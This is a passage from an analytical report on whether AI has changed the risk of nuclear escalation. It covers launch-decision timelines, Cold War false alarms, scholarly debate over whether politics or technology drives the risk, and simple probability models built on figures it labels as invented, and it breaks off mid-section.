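# Has AI changed the risk of nuclear escalation? The parts played by technology, diplomacy and international tension

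## What is nuclear escalation risk, and what would it mean for AI to change it?

Nuclear escalation is the movement of a dispute or war towards the use of nuclear weapons, or from limited nuclear use to larger use. Nuclear escalation risk is the chance of that happening over a given period. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Only the United States has used them in war, against Japan in August 1945, and governments and scholars have argued ever since about what raises or lowers the risk. They usually cite relations between rivals, the number and type of weapons, how quickly forces can fire, and how far leaders can trust their attack-warning systems. Artificial intelligence (AI) has recently been added to these factors, and analysts disagree about how much it affects the risk.

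*Understanding Escalation* (Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Army, uses an older definition of escalation in general as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. The two sides need not agree on where the threshold lies, so a state can escalate without knowing it.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) more formally describes a state as having, at any moment, some inclination to use its nuclear weapons and a threshold that the inclination must reach before it does so. Nobody knows either level exactly, so the model gives each a range of possible values, and the risk is the probability that the inclination reaches the threshold. According to the paper, tension with other states is perhaps the largest influence on inclination, and a false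 alarm can raise tension in one state but not in the other. The threshold depends on leaders' attitudes, the strength of the international norm against nuclear use, and hardware, since low-yield weapons may lower it. In this model, AI can change the risk only by changing the inclination or the threshold of someone who can launch.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental use

Deliberate use is use that leaders intend from the start. Hiroshima is the plain example.

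Inadvertent nuclear use results from actions that nobody intended to lead to it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American forces dropped depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, the submarine's commander ordered his crew to ready the torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. Baum and colleagues also cite accounts in which the commander was angry but never close to firing.

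Accidental use comes from a fault, a false alarm or an unauthorised act. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet ballistic missiles heading for North America when there were none, according to records at the National Security Archive. If the president had fired back, he would have done so deliberately, but the use would still count as accidental in this report because a fault led to the order.

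In practice these kinds of risk mix. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the Texas National Security Review retells an incident from the same weeks of 1962. A bear at the perimeter of a base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off an intruder alert, and a trivial fault meant that an airfield in Wisconsin sounded the alarm for the start of a war instead. The crisis made the false alarm believable, but an officer caught the mistake before interceptors with nuclear weapons took off.

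### From the first satellite signal to the order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures through which leaders receive warning, make decisions and give orders to nuclear forces. The American NC3 system has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

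*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes how these parts would work together if Russia fired missiles at the United States. The most important commands at the start would be NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and STRATCOM, which runs American nuclear forces.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust of the missiles and sends the data to warning teams |
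| 4 | The teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report no, medium or high confidence in a nuclear threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the response options, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight; the teams confirm the attack |
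| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–18 | The president chooses an option, and the Pentagon's war room checks his identity by code |
| 18–20 | The war room sends the launch order to submarines, missile silos and bombers |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order; missile crews set targets and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode in the United States |

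According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States assesses an attack using two independent kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, typically infrared satellites and radar. In the table, the radars report between minutes 10 and 15, after the president has been briefed and has begun to deliberate, so he has only one kind of evidence for part of the only time he has to think.

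The length of that stretch is disputed, and all the figures are reconstructions. Blair's timeline allows about seven minutes. A Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority reports estimates of under ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, subtracts the time needed to rule out a false alarm and to get the missiles out of the ground, which leaves two or three minutes at best. The president needs nobody's agreement, and in Blair's account his advisers stay silent unless he asks them something. Some fail to join the call in time. Blair also knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly passed on a practice launch order as a real one.

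The warning time could also be much shorter than thirty minutes. Missiles from a submarine near the American coast might take half as long. A missile from Kaliningrad, the Russian enclave on the Baltic, would reach London in about six minutes, according to The Independent. China is building its own warning system. According to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre in three to four minutes. Much less is publicly known about what happens in Beijing after that.

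Planning to decide so fast makes sense for weapons that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos. Launch on warning allows a state to retaliate after it detects an attack but before the warheads land. (Lewis and others call the American version "launch under attack".) As early as 1968, Strategic Air Command, then in charge of American bombers and land-based missiles, favoured a "fire on warning" doctrine as protection against Soviet submarine strikes on the silos, according to a history collected by the National Security Archive (2019). Planners wrote the option into the American war plan under Presidents Carter and Reagan.

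Firing on warning remains an option for a president. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* points out that no rule requires it, because American forces can withstand a first attack. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack is called second-strike capability, and submarines provide most of it. In Blair's timeline, they start firing at minute 35, after Russian warheads have landed, but they could wait a day if the order allowed it.

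Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed rival has a strong reason to strike first or to race for advantage. When all rivals have a secure second strike, none gains much by shooting first. Critics of launch on warning think it leaves stability vulnerable to a false alarm. Its defenders reply, in the Congressional Research Service's summary, that a president can always choose to wait, that he would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack, and that having both a prompt and a delayed option strengthens deterrence. This defence depends on the leader's confidence that enough of his forces would survive an attack, because a leader who has begun to doubt that cannot let the minutes in the table run out.

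### First-order and second-order effects

AI could enter this picture by two routes.

A first-order effect is a change in how well an existing nuclear task gets done because AI now helps to do it. Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile warning already relies on rule-based programs, which identify a launch and its path and pass the result to human operators for checking. If a newer AI tool for classifying radar tracks labelled a piece of space debris as a warhead at minute 12, and the operators accepted the label, the president would hear that radar had confirmed the attack, with five minutes left. First-order effects can also be good. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (2026) that quicker detection might give a president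 more time to make a prudent decision.

A second-order effect is a change in what states believe, fear, build, threaten or decide because AI exists, whether or not anyone uses it in NC3. Suppose a state keeps its nuclear missiles on trucks and comes to fear that a rival's AI can search satellite images quickly enough to find them. In a crisis, it disperses the trucks from their garrisons. The rival sees the missiles moving and may conclude that an attack is coming. This can happen without either state using AI in its launch procedures, and even if the rival's tracking system doesn't work, because the first state only has to fear that it does.

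The roundtable's *Introduction* lists graver reactions to the same fear: a state might adopt launch on warning for weapons it used to consider safe, or give field commanders the authority to fire in case an attack cuts them off from the capital. It also allows that good machine analysis could have the opposite effect, by helping leaders tell a real signal from noise and keeping a crisis calm. "Second-order" therefore describes only how AI affects the risk. We need evidence to judge how large the effect is and whether it raises or lowers the risk.

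### Three claims in one

A sceptical view of AI's importance runs like this: relations between states set the risk of nuclear escalation, command and control is much as it was in the early 2010s, and AI has so far had only direct, limited effects. People tend to accept or reject this whole. It contains three separate claims:

- Politics drives the risk.
- Nuclear command and control has changed little since the early 2010s.
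- The effects of AI are only first-order.

Each of these claims can be true or false regardless of the others. If rivalry between Washington and Beijing drives most of the risk, and part of that rivalry comes from each side's fear of the other's AI, then politics drives the risk and AI has a considerable indirect effect. If a state has kept the same radars and procedures since 2012, a rival's new method for finding submarines would still threaten its submarines. A state could also change its command and control a great deal without AI, by replacing every satellite and radio in its NC3 with better ones that contain none. And if false alarms turned out to matter more than politics, we would still have to ask how old the equipment is and whether AI has any part in it.

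Vaddi is a living example of a mixed position. He calls nuclear use "inherently a political decision", and in the same ChinaTalk conversation he says that even a 10 percent rise in the danger to American submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces. (He does not think that AI is close to making the oceans transparent. Chris McGuire, another former official in the conversation, is much more worried.)

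### Compared with what?

AI has changed the risk of nuclear escalation if today's risk differs from what it would be in the same world without AI. We can't observe that world, and 2012 is a poor substitute because much else has changed since then. For example, Russia invaded Ukraine, and the Pentagon's estimate of China's stockpile rose from the low 200s of warheads in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024.

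Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of nuclear use was 0.5 percent in 2012 and is 1 percent now, but would be 0.9 percent now without AI. Attributing the whole rise since 2012 to AI would put its effect at half a percentage point, when AI added only a tenth of a point. If the chance without AI would instead be 1.2 percent now, AI has reduced the risk by 0.2 percentage points, even though the risk has doubled since 2012.

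The imaginary world without AI should also leave out any political tension that AI helped to create. If AI has added to tension, then tension is an intervening variable, a factor that passes on or strengthens the effect of a cause without being the original cause. Removing only the software and holding tension at its present level would hide this part of AI's effect. How much tension to remove is a matter of judgement, and differences in that judgement probably explain a good part of the disagreement about AI and nuclear risk.

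Nobody knows the real numbers. Mazarr and colleagues conclude that escalatory risk cannot be reduced to a single figure, and *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war*, a Brookings commentary written during the alarm over Ukraine in autumn 2022, recommends relative claims such as "more than yesterday". A defensible answer about AI will probably be relative too, stating whether AI has raised or lowered the risk, whether by a little or a lot, and with what confidence.

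### Why the years since 1945 cannot settle it

There has been no nuclear war for 81 years, but that does not prove the risk is low. If the chance of nuclear war were a steady 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be about 44 percent (0.99^81). At 0.1 percent a year it would be 92 percent, and at 3 percent a year about 8 percent. The record is therefore evidence against a steady risk of several percent a year, but it is consistent with any lower rate.

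The risk of nuclear war is highly uncertain. Hellman considers annual failure rates for nuclear deterrence ranging from one in 100 million, which he would accept, to 1 percent, at which a child born today would more likely than not live to see a nuclear war. Lundgren applied Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to 66 years of nuclear history. He put the expected probability of a nuclear war in that period above 50 percent, which, if correct, means the world was lucky to avoid one.

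The record is even weaker evidence of AI's effect, because AI has mattered for only a few of those years. Suppose AI doubled the annual risk from 1 percent to 2 percent five years ago. The chance of five years without nuclear war would have fallen from about 95 percent to 90 percent. Five years without nuclear war would therefore be likely whether or not AI had doubled the risk.

Close calls offer more cases to study, but they are hard to turn into a probability. Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents, including the Second World War itself, and declined to calculate one because that would require knowing how close each incident came. Some experts think that many of the incidents came very near to nuclear war, while at least one historian of the subject thinks that none since 1945 did. Even people directly involved have disagreed. According to Brookings, President Kennedy put the odds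 of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, while McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put them at one in a hundred.

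## Does politics or technology drive nuclear escalation?

The claim about politics is the oldest of the three in the sceptical view. Scholars disagreed about whether weapons themselves make wars more likely long before anyone worried about AI. Those who think they do usually rely on offence-defence theory, which the political scientist Robert Jervis set out in 1978. According to this theory, war is more likely when attacking is easier than defending, because the side that strikes first gains the most. The danger grows when states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones, since a state that arms to protect itself frightens its neighbours into arming too. Scholars call this the security dilemma.

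Keir Lieber tested the theory in *War and the Engineers* (2005) on railways, rifled guns and artillery, tanks, and nuclear weapons. He concluded that power politics is a far better explanation of why states go to war than the balance between attack and defence.

### The case for politics

Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, makes the same argument about AI, hypersonic missiles and other new weapons. He argues that states use new tools to pursue aims they already had, much as a baker and an arsonist use fire for different purposes, and that acquiring a new tool rarely changes those aims.

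Kroenig first disputes the "use it or lose it" argument, which usually holds that if a new technology puts a state's nuclear weapons at risk, the state will fire them in a crisis before it can lose them. He calls this a false dilemma because a frightened state has many options besides launching a nuclear attack and suffering one. It can hide its missiles, offer terms, or give up what it wanted. Starting a nuclear war with a nuclear-armed opponent is the riskiest and most damaging choice it could make, and mainstream deterrence theory predicts that states will be reluctant to make it.

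Kroenig is right that the dilemma is false, but some of the other options are dangerous too. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* warns that countries with vulnerable command systems may take risky steps to protect their arsenals during a crisis. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge describes a worse option in an article on a possible war between the United States and China. If American conventional attacks seemed to threaten China's ability to retaliate, Chinese leaders might see limited nuclear use as their least bad response, despite their policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

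Kroenig also doubts that an even balance of power keeps the peace. He draws on the bargaining model of war, in which rivals could nearly always find a settlement better for both than fighting. They fight when they disagree about who would win, or when neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Rough equality makes the outcome harder to predict, and Kroenig cites evidence that wars are more common between equals. Clear nuclear superiority might therefore be more stable than parity. This contradicts the usual account of strategic stability, in which danger begins when one side can hope to disarm the other.

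His broadest complaint is that writers on the subject treat states as identical black boxes, when states want different things. As evidence, he cites the International Crisis Behavior Project data set, which lists 17 Cold War crises between the Soviet Union and nuclear-armed opponents. Moscow started 13 of them. If each side had been equally likely to start a crisis, the chance of Moscow starting 13 or more would have been about 2.5 percent. Both sides had nuclear weapons and missiles, so the imbalance probably reflects a difference in what they wanted.

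However, the count covers only who started each crisis, not what then made nuclear use more or less likely. Politics and technology were also hard to separate in the most dangerous of these crises, the Cuban missile crisis. Many historians think Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba partly because the Soviet Union was well behind the United States in intercontinental missiles.

To study escalation after a war has begun, Talmadge (2019) examined three Cold War cases in *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, one each on nuclear weapons, precision targeting, and the targeting of an opponent's command and control. She asked whether the technology had started the pressure to escalate or had passed on pressure from elsewhere.

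The nuclear case was MC 48, a 1954 NATO strategy built on the threat of massive retaliation. South Asian Voices' *The People Behind the Guns*, a commentary on her article, reports her finding that NATO adopted the strategy when the technology needed to carry it out was still rudimentary, and that policymakers grew more cautious about escalation as the weapons became good enough. If technology had been driving the threats, they should have become bolder as the weapons improved.

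The other two kinds of technology look more dangerous, because a state that can hit missiles and command posts precisely has more to gain from striking first. Talmadge accepts that a belief in this advantage can contribute to inadvertent escalation. But Grauer (2020) reports in *Article Review 137* that, across Talmadge's three cases, the new capabilities only rarely created a reason to escalate on their own. Political and military leaders had chosen to develop them, and the capabilities then sped up pressures that came from other political and military considerations. Talmadge therefore classes technology as an intervening variable, sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient. In a 2023 talk on work in progress, she went further, presenting a preliminary finding that where new technology and escalation did occur together, policymakers had usually created the link deliberately.

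This is good evidence against the idea that weapons force leaders into a nuclear war they don't want, but it has limits as a guide to AI. NATO and the Soviet Union never fought the war that MC 48 was written for, so we know how leaders planned and made threats but can only guess how they would have behaved under attack. Another limit is that governments ordered the Cold War weapons, while AI comes largely from commercial companies and any rival can buy or copy much of it. Leaders therefore have less say over when AI arrives and who has it.

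South Asian Voices applies Talmadge's framework to India and Pakistan, with mixed results. India bombed targets inside Pakistan in 2019 without the Rafale fighters that its prime minister later said he had missed, so a lack of technology did not stop it. The commentary's other example is the Kargil conflict of 1999, which Pakistan began a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons. Pakistan used an old operational plan, which the commentary takes as a sign that the bomb did not cause the conflict. But if Pakistan left the plan unused for years and carried it out soon after a nuclear test, the bomb may have made it look safe to try. In Talmadge's terms, the technology would then have been necessary but not sufficient.

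History also gives reason to doubt predictions of upheaval. Sechser, Narang and Talmadge point out in *Emerging Technologies and International Stability* that most military inventions bring small improvements and some disappoint badly. When armies began using poison gas in the First World War, many people expected it to transform war, but it proved less practical than ordinary explosives. Machine guns and barbed wire did transform the fighting, until tanks countered them.

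The same paper names nuclear weapons as the obvious exception and suggests that ballistic missiles may have made crises less stable by cutting the time for decisions. Both technologies are central to nuclear escalation. The president has only minutes to deliberate because missiles fly fast, whatever the politics of the day. So technology has changed nuclear risk profoundly at least once. Whether AI is more like the missile or poison gas depends on AI itself, and can't be settled by the general argument for politics.

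### The case for technology

Lieber himself supplied one of the best-known arguments on the other side. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), he and Daryl Press argued that nuclear arsenals are becoming easier to destroy. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them. States have protected their weapons mainly by hardening them, as with missiles in concrete silos, or by hiding them, as with submarines and missiles on trucks. Greater accuracy weakens the first protection and better sensors weaken the second. (AI could help to sort the sensor data.)

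The article is consistent with his book, because an arsenal can be vulnerable for decades without a war if nobody wants to attack it. The article challenges the belief that a state with a secure second strike will keep it indefinitely.

How far the process has gone is disputed. A memo in a Stanton Foundation (2022) collection on strategic stability states that advanced countries can find, or will soon be able to find, the mobile launchers that China and North Korea depend on. It adds that the conditions for "splendid counterforce", a strike that would leave the victim almost nothing to retaliate with, have not yet been met. A defender may fear such a strike well before an attacker could carry it out, because the attacker would need to be almost certain of finding every launcher, while the defender may start to worry once it can no longer be sure of hiding most of them.

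Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, bases his account of AI on this kind of fear. He takes three causes of inadvertent escalation from the political scientist Barry Posen and asks how AI would affect each.

- **The security dilemma.** A state may add AI to conventional weapons for its own defence, and a rival may see a threat to its nuclear forces. Each side's countermeasures then confirm the other's suspicion.
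- **The fog of war.** Leaders in a crisis already have too much information and too little of it reliable. AI makes it easier to produce false reports, such as one of missiles leaving their garrisons, and a third party could use them to set two nuclear rivals against each other.
- **Offensive doctrine.** Armed forces often plan to hit command centres and air defences early in a war. If AI makes those strikes faster and more precise, the victim may take a conventional campaign for the opening of an attack on its nuclear weapons.

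In all three, escalation depends mostly on what leaders believe. Johnson argues that a new capability affects escalation only so far as it changes how states expect their adversaries to perform in battle. The risk of inadvertent escalation depends less on whether American forces could limit the damage from a nuclear exchange than on whether Beijing thinks they could. He reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate American military AI, often relying on outdated or inaccurate figures. This is probably his most useful evidence, because it concerns a belief that already exists. Much of the rest describes what might happen, and he acknowledges that the effect of AI-aided disinformation on a nuclear crisis is "empirically untested".

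AI can also affect nuclear escalation through disagreement about what deterrence means. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) starts from Kenneth Waltz's argument that nuclear weapons make states cautious because anyone can calculate what a nuclear war would do. Deterrence of this kind works best if rivals read each other's signals in roughly the same way, and Zatsepina argues that Russia and the West don't. Russian "strategic deterrence", which entered the country's military doctrine in 2010, combines military and non-military pressure continuously, in peace and war. She describes the tradition behind it as one of coercive signals, deliberate ambiguity and early escalation.

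AI could widen that gap. During a crisis, Russia might put some missile units on alert as a warning, with no intention of going further. A Western system built on Western assumptions might classify the alert as preparation for an attack and recommend a matching alert. A Russian system might then classify the Western response as the hostile move its designers expected. Both systems would have worked as designed, each applying its makers' idea of deterrence faster than officials could question it.

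The example is invented, and Zatsepina offers no real one. She calls her analysis conceptual and makes no claim about what AI Russia uses in nuclear decisions. She also reports the opposite case, in which AI gives leaders a faster and more accurate picture or helps them rehearse a crisis from the adversary's side. She thinks these benefits need transparency and trust that nuclear rivals now lack. That seems too strong for some of the benefits, because a government can use a simulation to train its own officials without trusting anyone abroad.

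### Does "politics comes first" mean that AI adds little?

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Kroenig thinks the effect of technology depends on what states want to do with it. Johnson thinks it depends on what states believe about the technology, and Zatsepina thinks it depends on existing ideas of deterrence. None of them argues that technology would start a nuclear war by itself. The sceptical view goes further and holds that AI adds little because politics comes first. Whether that follows depends on how politics and AI combine.

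Suppose nuclear weapons are used only as a result of serious crises. The yearly risk of nuclear use is then the chance of such a crisis multiplied by the chance that it ends in nuclear use. In the invented figures below, politics determines the chance of a crisis, and AI raises the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear use from 1 percent to 2 percent.

| Relations between rivals | Yearly chance of a serious crisis | Yearly chance of nuclear use without AI | Yearly chance of nuclear use with AI |
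|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Tense | 20% | 0.20% | 0.40% |

Moving from calm to tense relations multiplies the risk by twenty, while adding AI doubles it. Politics therefore has the larger effect, but AI adds far more risk when relations are tense (0.2 percentage points) than when they are calm (0.01). If risk works like this, evidence that politics has a large effect is a reason to worry more about AI during periods of tension.

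Talmadge's finding is more consistent with technology and politics multiplying each other's effects than with their effects adding up. A factor that is sometimes necessary and rarely sufficient does little by itself, but in some cases the escalation would not have happened without it. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* describes a similar combination. In a conflict over Taiwan, South Korea or Lithuania, a US rival might think it cares more about the outcome than Washington does. Such differences in resolve are old, but according to the article they are more dangerous when the conventional military balance also encourages the rival.

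Computer networks are another example. Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* traces the risks in nuclear command back to the Cold War and argues that modern information technology compounds the problems of having several nuclear powers. It adds that cyber operations against command systems give states a reason to misrepresent the balance of power. A state that has broken into its opponent's command network cannot reveal this, because the opponent would then fix the weakness. The opponent therefore still believes that its forces will work, and bargains too hard. In the bargaining model that Kroenig favours, wars start from this kind of mistaken confidence.

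The table assumes that AI does not change the number of crises, which is doubtful because states may avoid crises they consider more dangerous. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a formal study of brinkmanship, finds that a higher risk of a conventional war accidentally turning nuclear makes that war worse for a challenger, so the defender can sometimes deter the challenger with smaller forces. If AI doubled the danger of each crisis but made states wary enough to have half as many, the yearly risk would stay the same. But leaders can only be deterred by a danger they know about, so an unnoticed flaw in a warning system would not make them more careful.

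Kroenig's own conclusion is also much less reassuring than the sceptical view. He expects the greatest danger where new technology gives Russia or China a military advantage over a neighbour that the United States protects. In his scenario, Russia or China uses that advantage to seize territory before the United States can respond. The United States finds it hard to abandon an ally, so it fights. The conventional war could then turn nuclear, and Russia in particular might see a benefit in using nuclear weapons early.

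Kroenig counts AI among the technologies that could bring this about, through drone swarms and faster analysis of surveillance data. The sequence doesn't require AI in NC3, or even a real advantage, since he allows that Moscow and Beijing may be wrong about it. This is a second-order effect, and he concludes that the threat from new technology is "more pervasive than previously understood", because anything that shifts the local balance in Eastern Europe or the Indo-Pacific could start the sequence. His argument for the primacy of politics is therefore compatible with the view that AI adds a great deal to the risk.

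### Are the United States and its allies status quo powers?

Kroenig also argues that the same technology would strengthen stability in American and allied hands. This claim depends on his division of states into status quo powers, which want to keep the present order, and revisionist powers, which want to change it.

Kroenig does not address the charge that this is one-sided. His closest reply is that the United States did not use its large technological lead after the Cold War for aggression against nuclear-armed great powers or their allies. He finds it extremely difficult to imagine new technology prompting the United States or its allies to launch an armed attack on Russia or China.

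The record supports Kroenig on direct attacks on Russia and China, but less clearly elsewhere. American forces struck Syrian government targets in 2017 and 2018, while Russian forces were in the country supporting that government. Kroenig could answer that punishing the use of chemical weapons is not aggression, but then the record depends on who decides what counts as aggression. He also expects status quo powers to use force against regional revisionists "such as Iran and North Korea", and North Korea has nuclear weapons. A country can also stop being a status quo power. In January 2025 Donald Trump, then about to return to the presidency, declined to rule out force to gain control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally.

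A larger problem is that Russian and Chinese leaders have to act on their own reading of American intentions, even if Kroenig describes those intentions correctly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), both countries have long worried about an American nuclear first strike in a conflict, and they increasingly worry that they could not deter a non-nuclear one. The same study finds that all three countries appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on "entangled" targets, which serve both nuclear and conventional forces. If an American commander destroyed a Chinese radar to protect aircraft over Taiwan, Beijing might conclude that its nuclear forces were next. Even if China had started that war for revisionist reasons, the push towards nuclear use would have come from the status quo side's technology.

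The disagreement matters for policy because Kroenig wants the leading democracies to invest more in new technology, keep it from Russia and China, and preserve their lead. His claim that lopsided balances of power are more peaceful than equal ones supports this. But under the bargaining model, rapid shifts in power are also dangerous, as he acknowledges when he discusses Russian and Chinese gains. A state that expects to be much weaker in five years has a reason to fight now, or to take greater risks to protect its arsenal. The same applies to shifts that favour the United States. If American AI advanced so quickly that Beijing began to doubt its second strike, the lead might be stable once everyone had accepted it, but the years before that could be very dangerous.

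## How much does international tension raise the chance of nuclear use?

False alarms show how politics and technology can multiply each other's effects. A faulty machine produces the warning, and relations between the two states affect whether anyone believes it.

### Three Cold War alarms

On 9 November 1979, American screens showed 1,400 missiles because a war-game simulation had got into NORAD's live warning computers. The display looked convincing because the exercise was meant to portray an all-out attack. The duty officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly, found that the sensors had detected nothing, and judged the alarm false within minutes. By then Strategic Air Command had scrambled its bombers, according to Common Dreams (2016).

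On 3 June 1980 a defective computer chip caused a false warning of a missile attack. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles from submarines, then many more. NORAD told the officers there that it had no sign of an attack. The screens cleared and then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's display showed a different attack. The officers had good reason to suspect a fault, but bomber crews still started their engines. According to Common Dreams, the Pentagon also woke President Carter's national security adviser with news of a massive launch.

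The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, when glinting sunlight caused a satellite to report the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. He also knew the satellite system was new and unreliable, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He told his superiors it was a malfunction, though he later said he had been far from certain.

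US-Soviet relations were very bad at the time. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Petrov's decision shows that an alarm does not automatically lead to a launch, even when tension is high, but the attack reported to him was unusually implausible. He doubted it mainly because his screen showed only five missiles, and he would not have had that reason if it had shown 1,400.

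The alarm that went furthest up the chain of command came in January 1995, when relations between Russia and the United States were much friendlier. Russian radars picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a missile from an American submarine, and the warning reached President Yeltsin. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, knew of no other case in which warning of an attack led an American or Russian leader to consider firing immediately.

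### What tension does to a false alarm

International tension makes an alarm of an attack more believable, even to someone who stays calm. Suppose, using invented figures, that an alarm is 1,000 times as likely to appear during a real attack as when there is none. In quiet times, a duty officer might put the odds of an attack at one to a million. The alarm would raise those odds to one to a thousand, so a fault would still be by far the best explanation. In a grave crisis, the officer might start at one to a thousand, and the same alarm would make the odds even.

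According to work by Blair that Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD gave roughly equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about whether an attack was likely. Any two of these were enough for a high-confidence warning. During a crisis, intelligence would already point towards an attack, so one faulty sensor could trigger such a warning without confirmation from the other kind of sensor. NORAD was even prepared to count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have caused it.

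Russian practice appears to be similar. In a crisis, Russian staff can pass on a missile-attack signal from radar alone, although they may then apply stricter criteria and track the target for longer.

Forces are also on higher alert when tension is high. Even in peacetime, the United States and Russia keep hundreds of weapons ready to launch (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, 2016). In a crisis, bombers may disperse and more submarines may leave port, and the other side could misread these movements. Barrett notes in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that even a training exercise could look like preparation for an attack.

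There may also be less time to explain an alarm, especially if missile submarines move closer to the coast. Barrett and colleagues assume that staff take about three and a half minutes on average to explain an alarm from a single sensor, though some alarms take much longer. If the times follow an exponential distribution, the chance that an alarm is still unexplained after *w* minutes is e^(−w/3.5), which is about 1 percent after 16 minutes, 24 percent after five and 75 percent after one.

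A government can gain time by accepting weaker evidence of an attack. In Barrett and colleagues' central estimates, an American president facing an attack by land-based missiles has about 15 minutes to decide if he waits for both satellites and radar to detect it, and 20 if either is enough. The Russian figures are 11 and 16. Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries wait for both systems in calm periods but accept a warning from one in a crisis. Tension may therefore give a leader five more minutes, but with much worse information. Against a missile from a nearby submarine, a leader has almost no time to decide if both systems must detect it, and very little if one is enough.

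### A simple model of mistaken launch

A short formula brings these effects together:

yearly rate of mistaken launch = a × [f × p(crisis) + (1 − f) × p(calm)]

Here *a* is the number of serious false alarms a year and *f* is the share of time spent in crisis. The two *p* terms are the chances that a serious false alarm leads to a launch during a crisis and during calm.

Suppose, using invented figures, that one serious false alarm occurs every two years (a = 0.5) and states spend 2 percent of the time in crisis (f = 0.02), about a week a year. Suppose also that the chance of launch after an alarm is 1 in 100 in a crisis and 1 in 100,000 in calm. The yearly rate is then 0.5 × [0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.00001], or about 0.0105 percent, which is roughly one mistaken launch every 9,500 years.

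| Change to the invented figures | Yearly rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0105% | – |
| Half as many false alarms | 0.0052% | 50% |
| Half as much time in crisis | 0.0055% | 48% |
| Half the chance of launch in a crisis | 0.0055% | 48% |
| Half as many false alarms and half as much time in crisis | 0.0027% | 74% |

In this model, about 95 percent of the risk falls in the 2 percent of time spent in crisis. But every mistaken launch also needs a false alarm, so getting rid of false alarms would remove all of the risk. Because tension and false alarms multiply each other's effect, the shares of risk attributed to each can add up to far more than 100 percent.

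AI could change any of these terms. It could raise or lower *a*, depending on how reliable AI-aided warning is. It could also change *p* by affecting how people respond to an alarm, or *f* by making crises more or less common.

The 95 percent figure depends on the assumption that a false alarm is 1,000 times as dangerous in a crisis as in calm. If crises take up 2 percent of the time, they account for most of the risk only when that ratio is above 49. At a ratio of 20, calm periods would account for about 70 percent of the risk. Nobody knows the ratio, because no false alarm has led to a launch, either in a crisis or in calm.

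The formula also treats false alarms as equally common in crisis and calm. They are probably more common in a crisis, because military activity rises and warning staff take weaker signals seriously. The formula covers only launches that follow a false alarm, so it leaves out cases where a leader knowingly uses nuclear weapons to avoid losing a war.

### Estimates from the false-alarm record

Barrett and colleagues built a much more detailed version for the United States and Russia, using the little public data available. NORAD called a first-level conference whenever one kind of sensor suggested an attack, which happened between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983, nearly 1,000 times in all. It called second-level conferences, for more serious indications, twice a year in three of those years and not at all in the other four. A third-level conference brings in the president, and there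 is no public record of the United States holding one for a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues treat the 1983 Soviet alarm as roughly a second-level event and the 1995 rocket as a third-level one.

To estimate tension, they use Hellman's estimates of how many grave crises occurred in 50 years. His best estimate was one (Cuba) and his upper estimate was three. They assume a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days, which on average puts the two countries in crisis about 0.16 percent of the time, or 14 hours a year.

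They had almost no evidence about whether leaders would decide to launch. For calm periods they had one case, in which Yeltsin did not fire, and their statistical method turns this into an average launch probability of one in three. For crises they had no cases, so they treated every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which gives an average of one in two. These figures apply only to alarms that have already reached a leader, but they still seem very high to me as estimates of the chance that a president would launch.

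They ran the model under two assumptions about calm periods:

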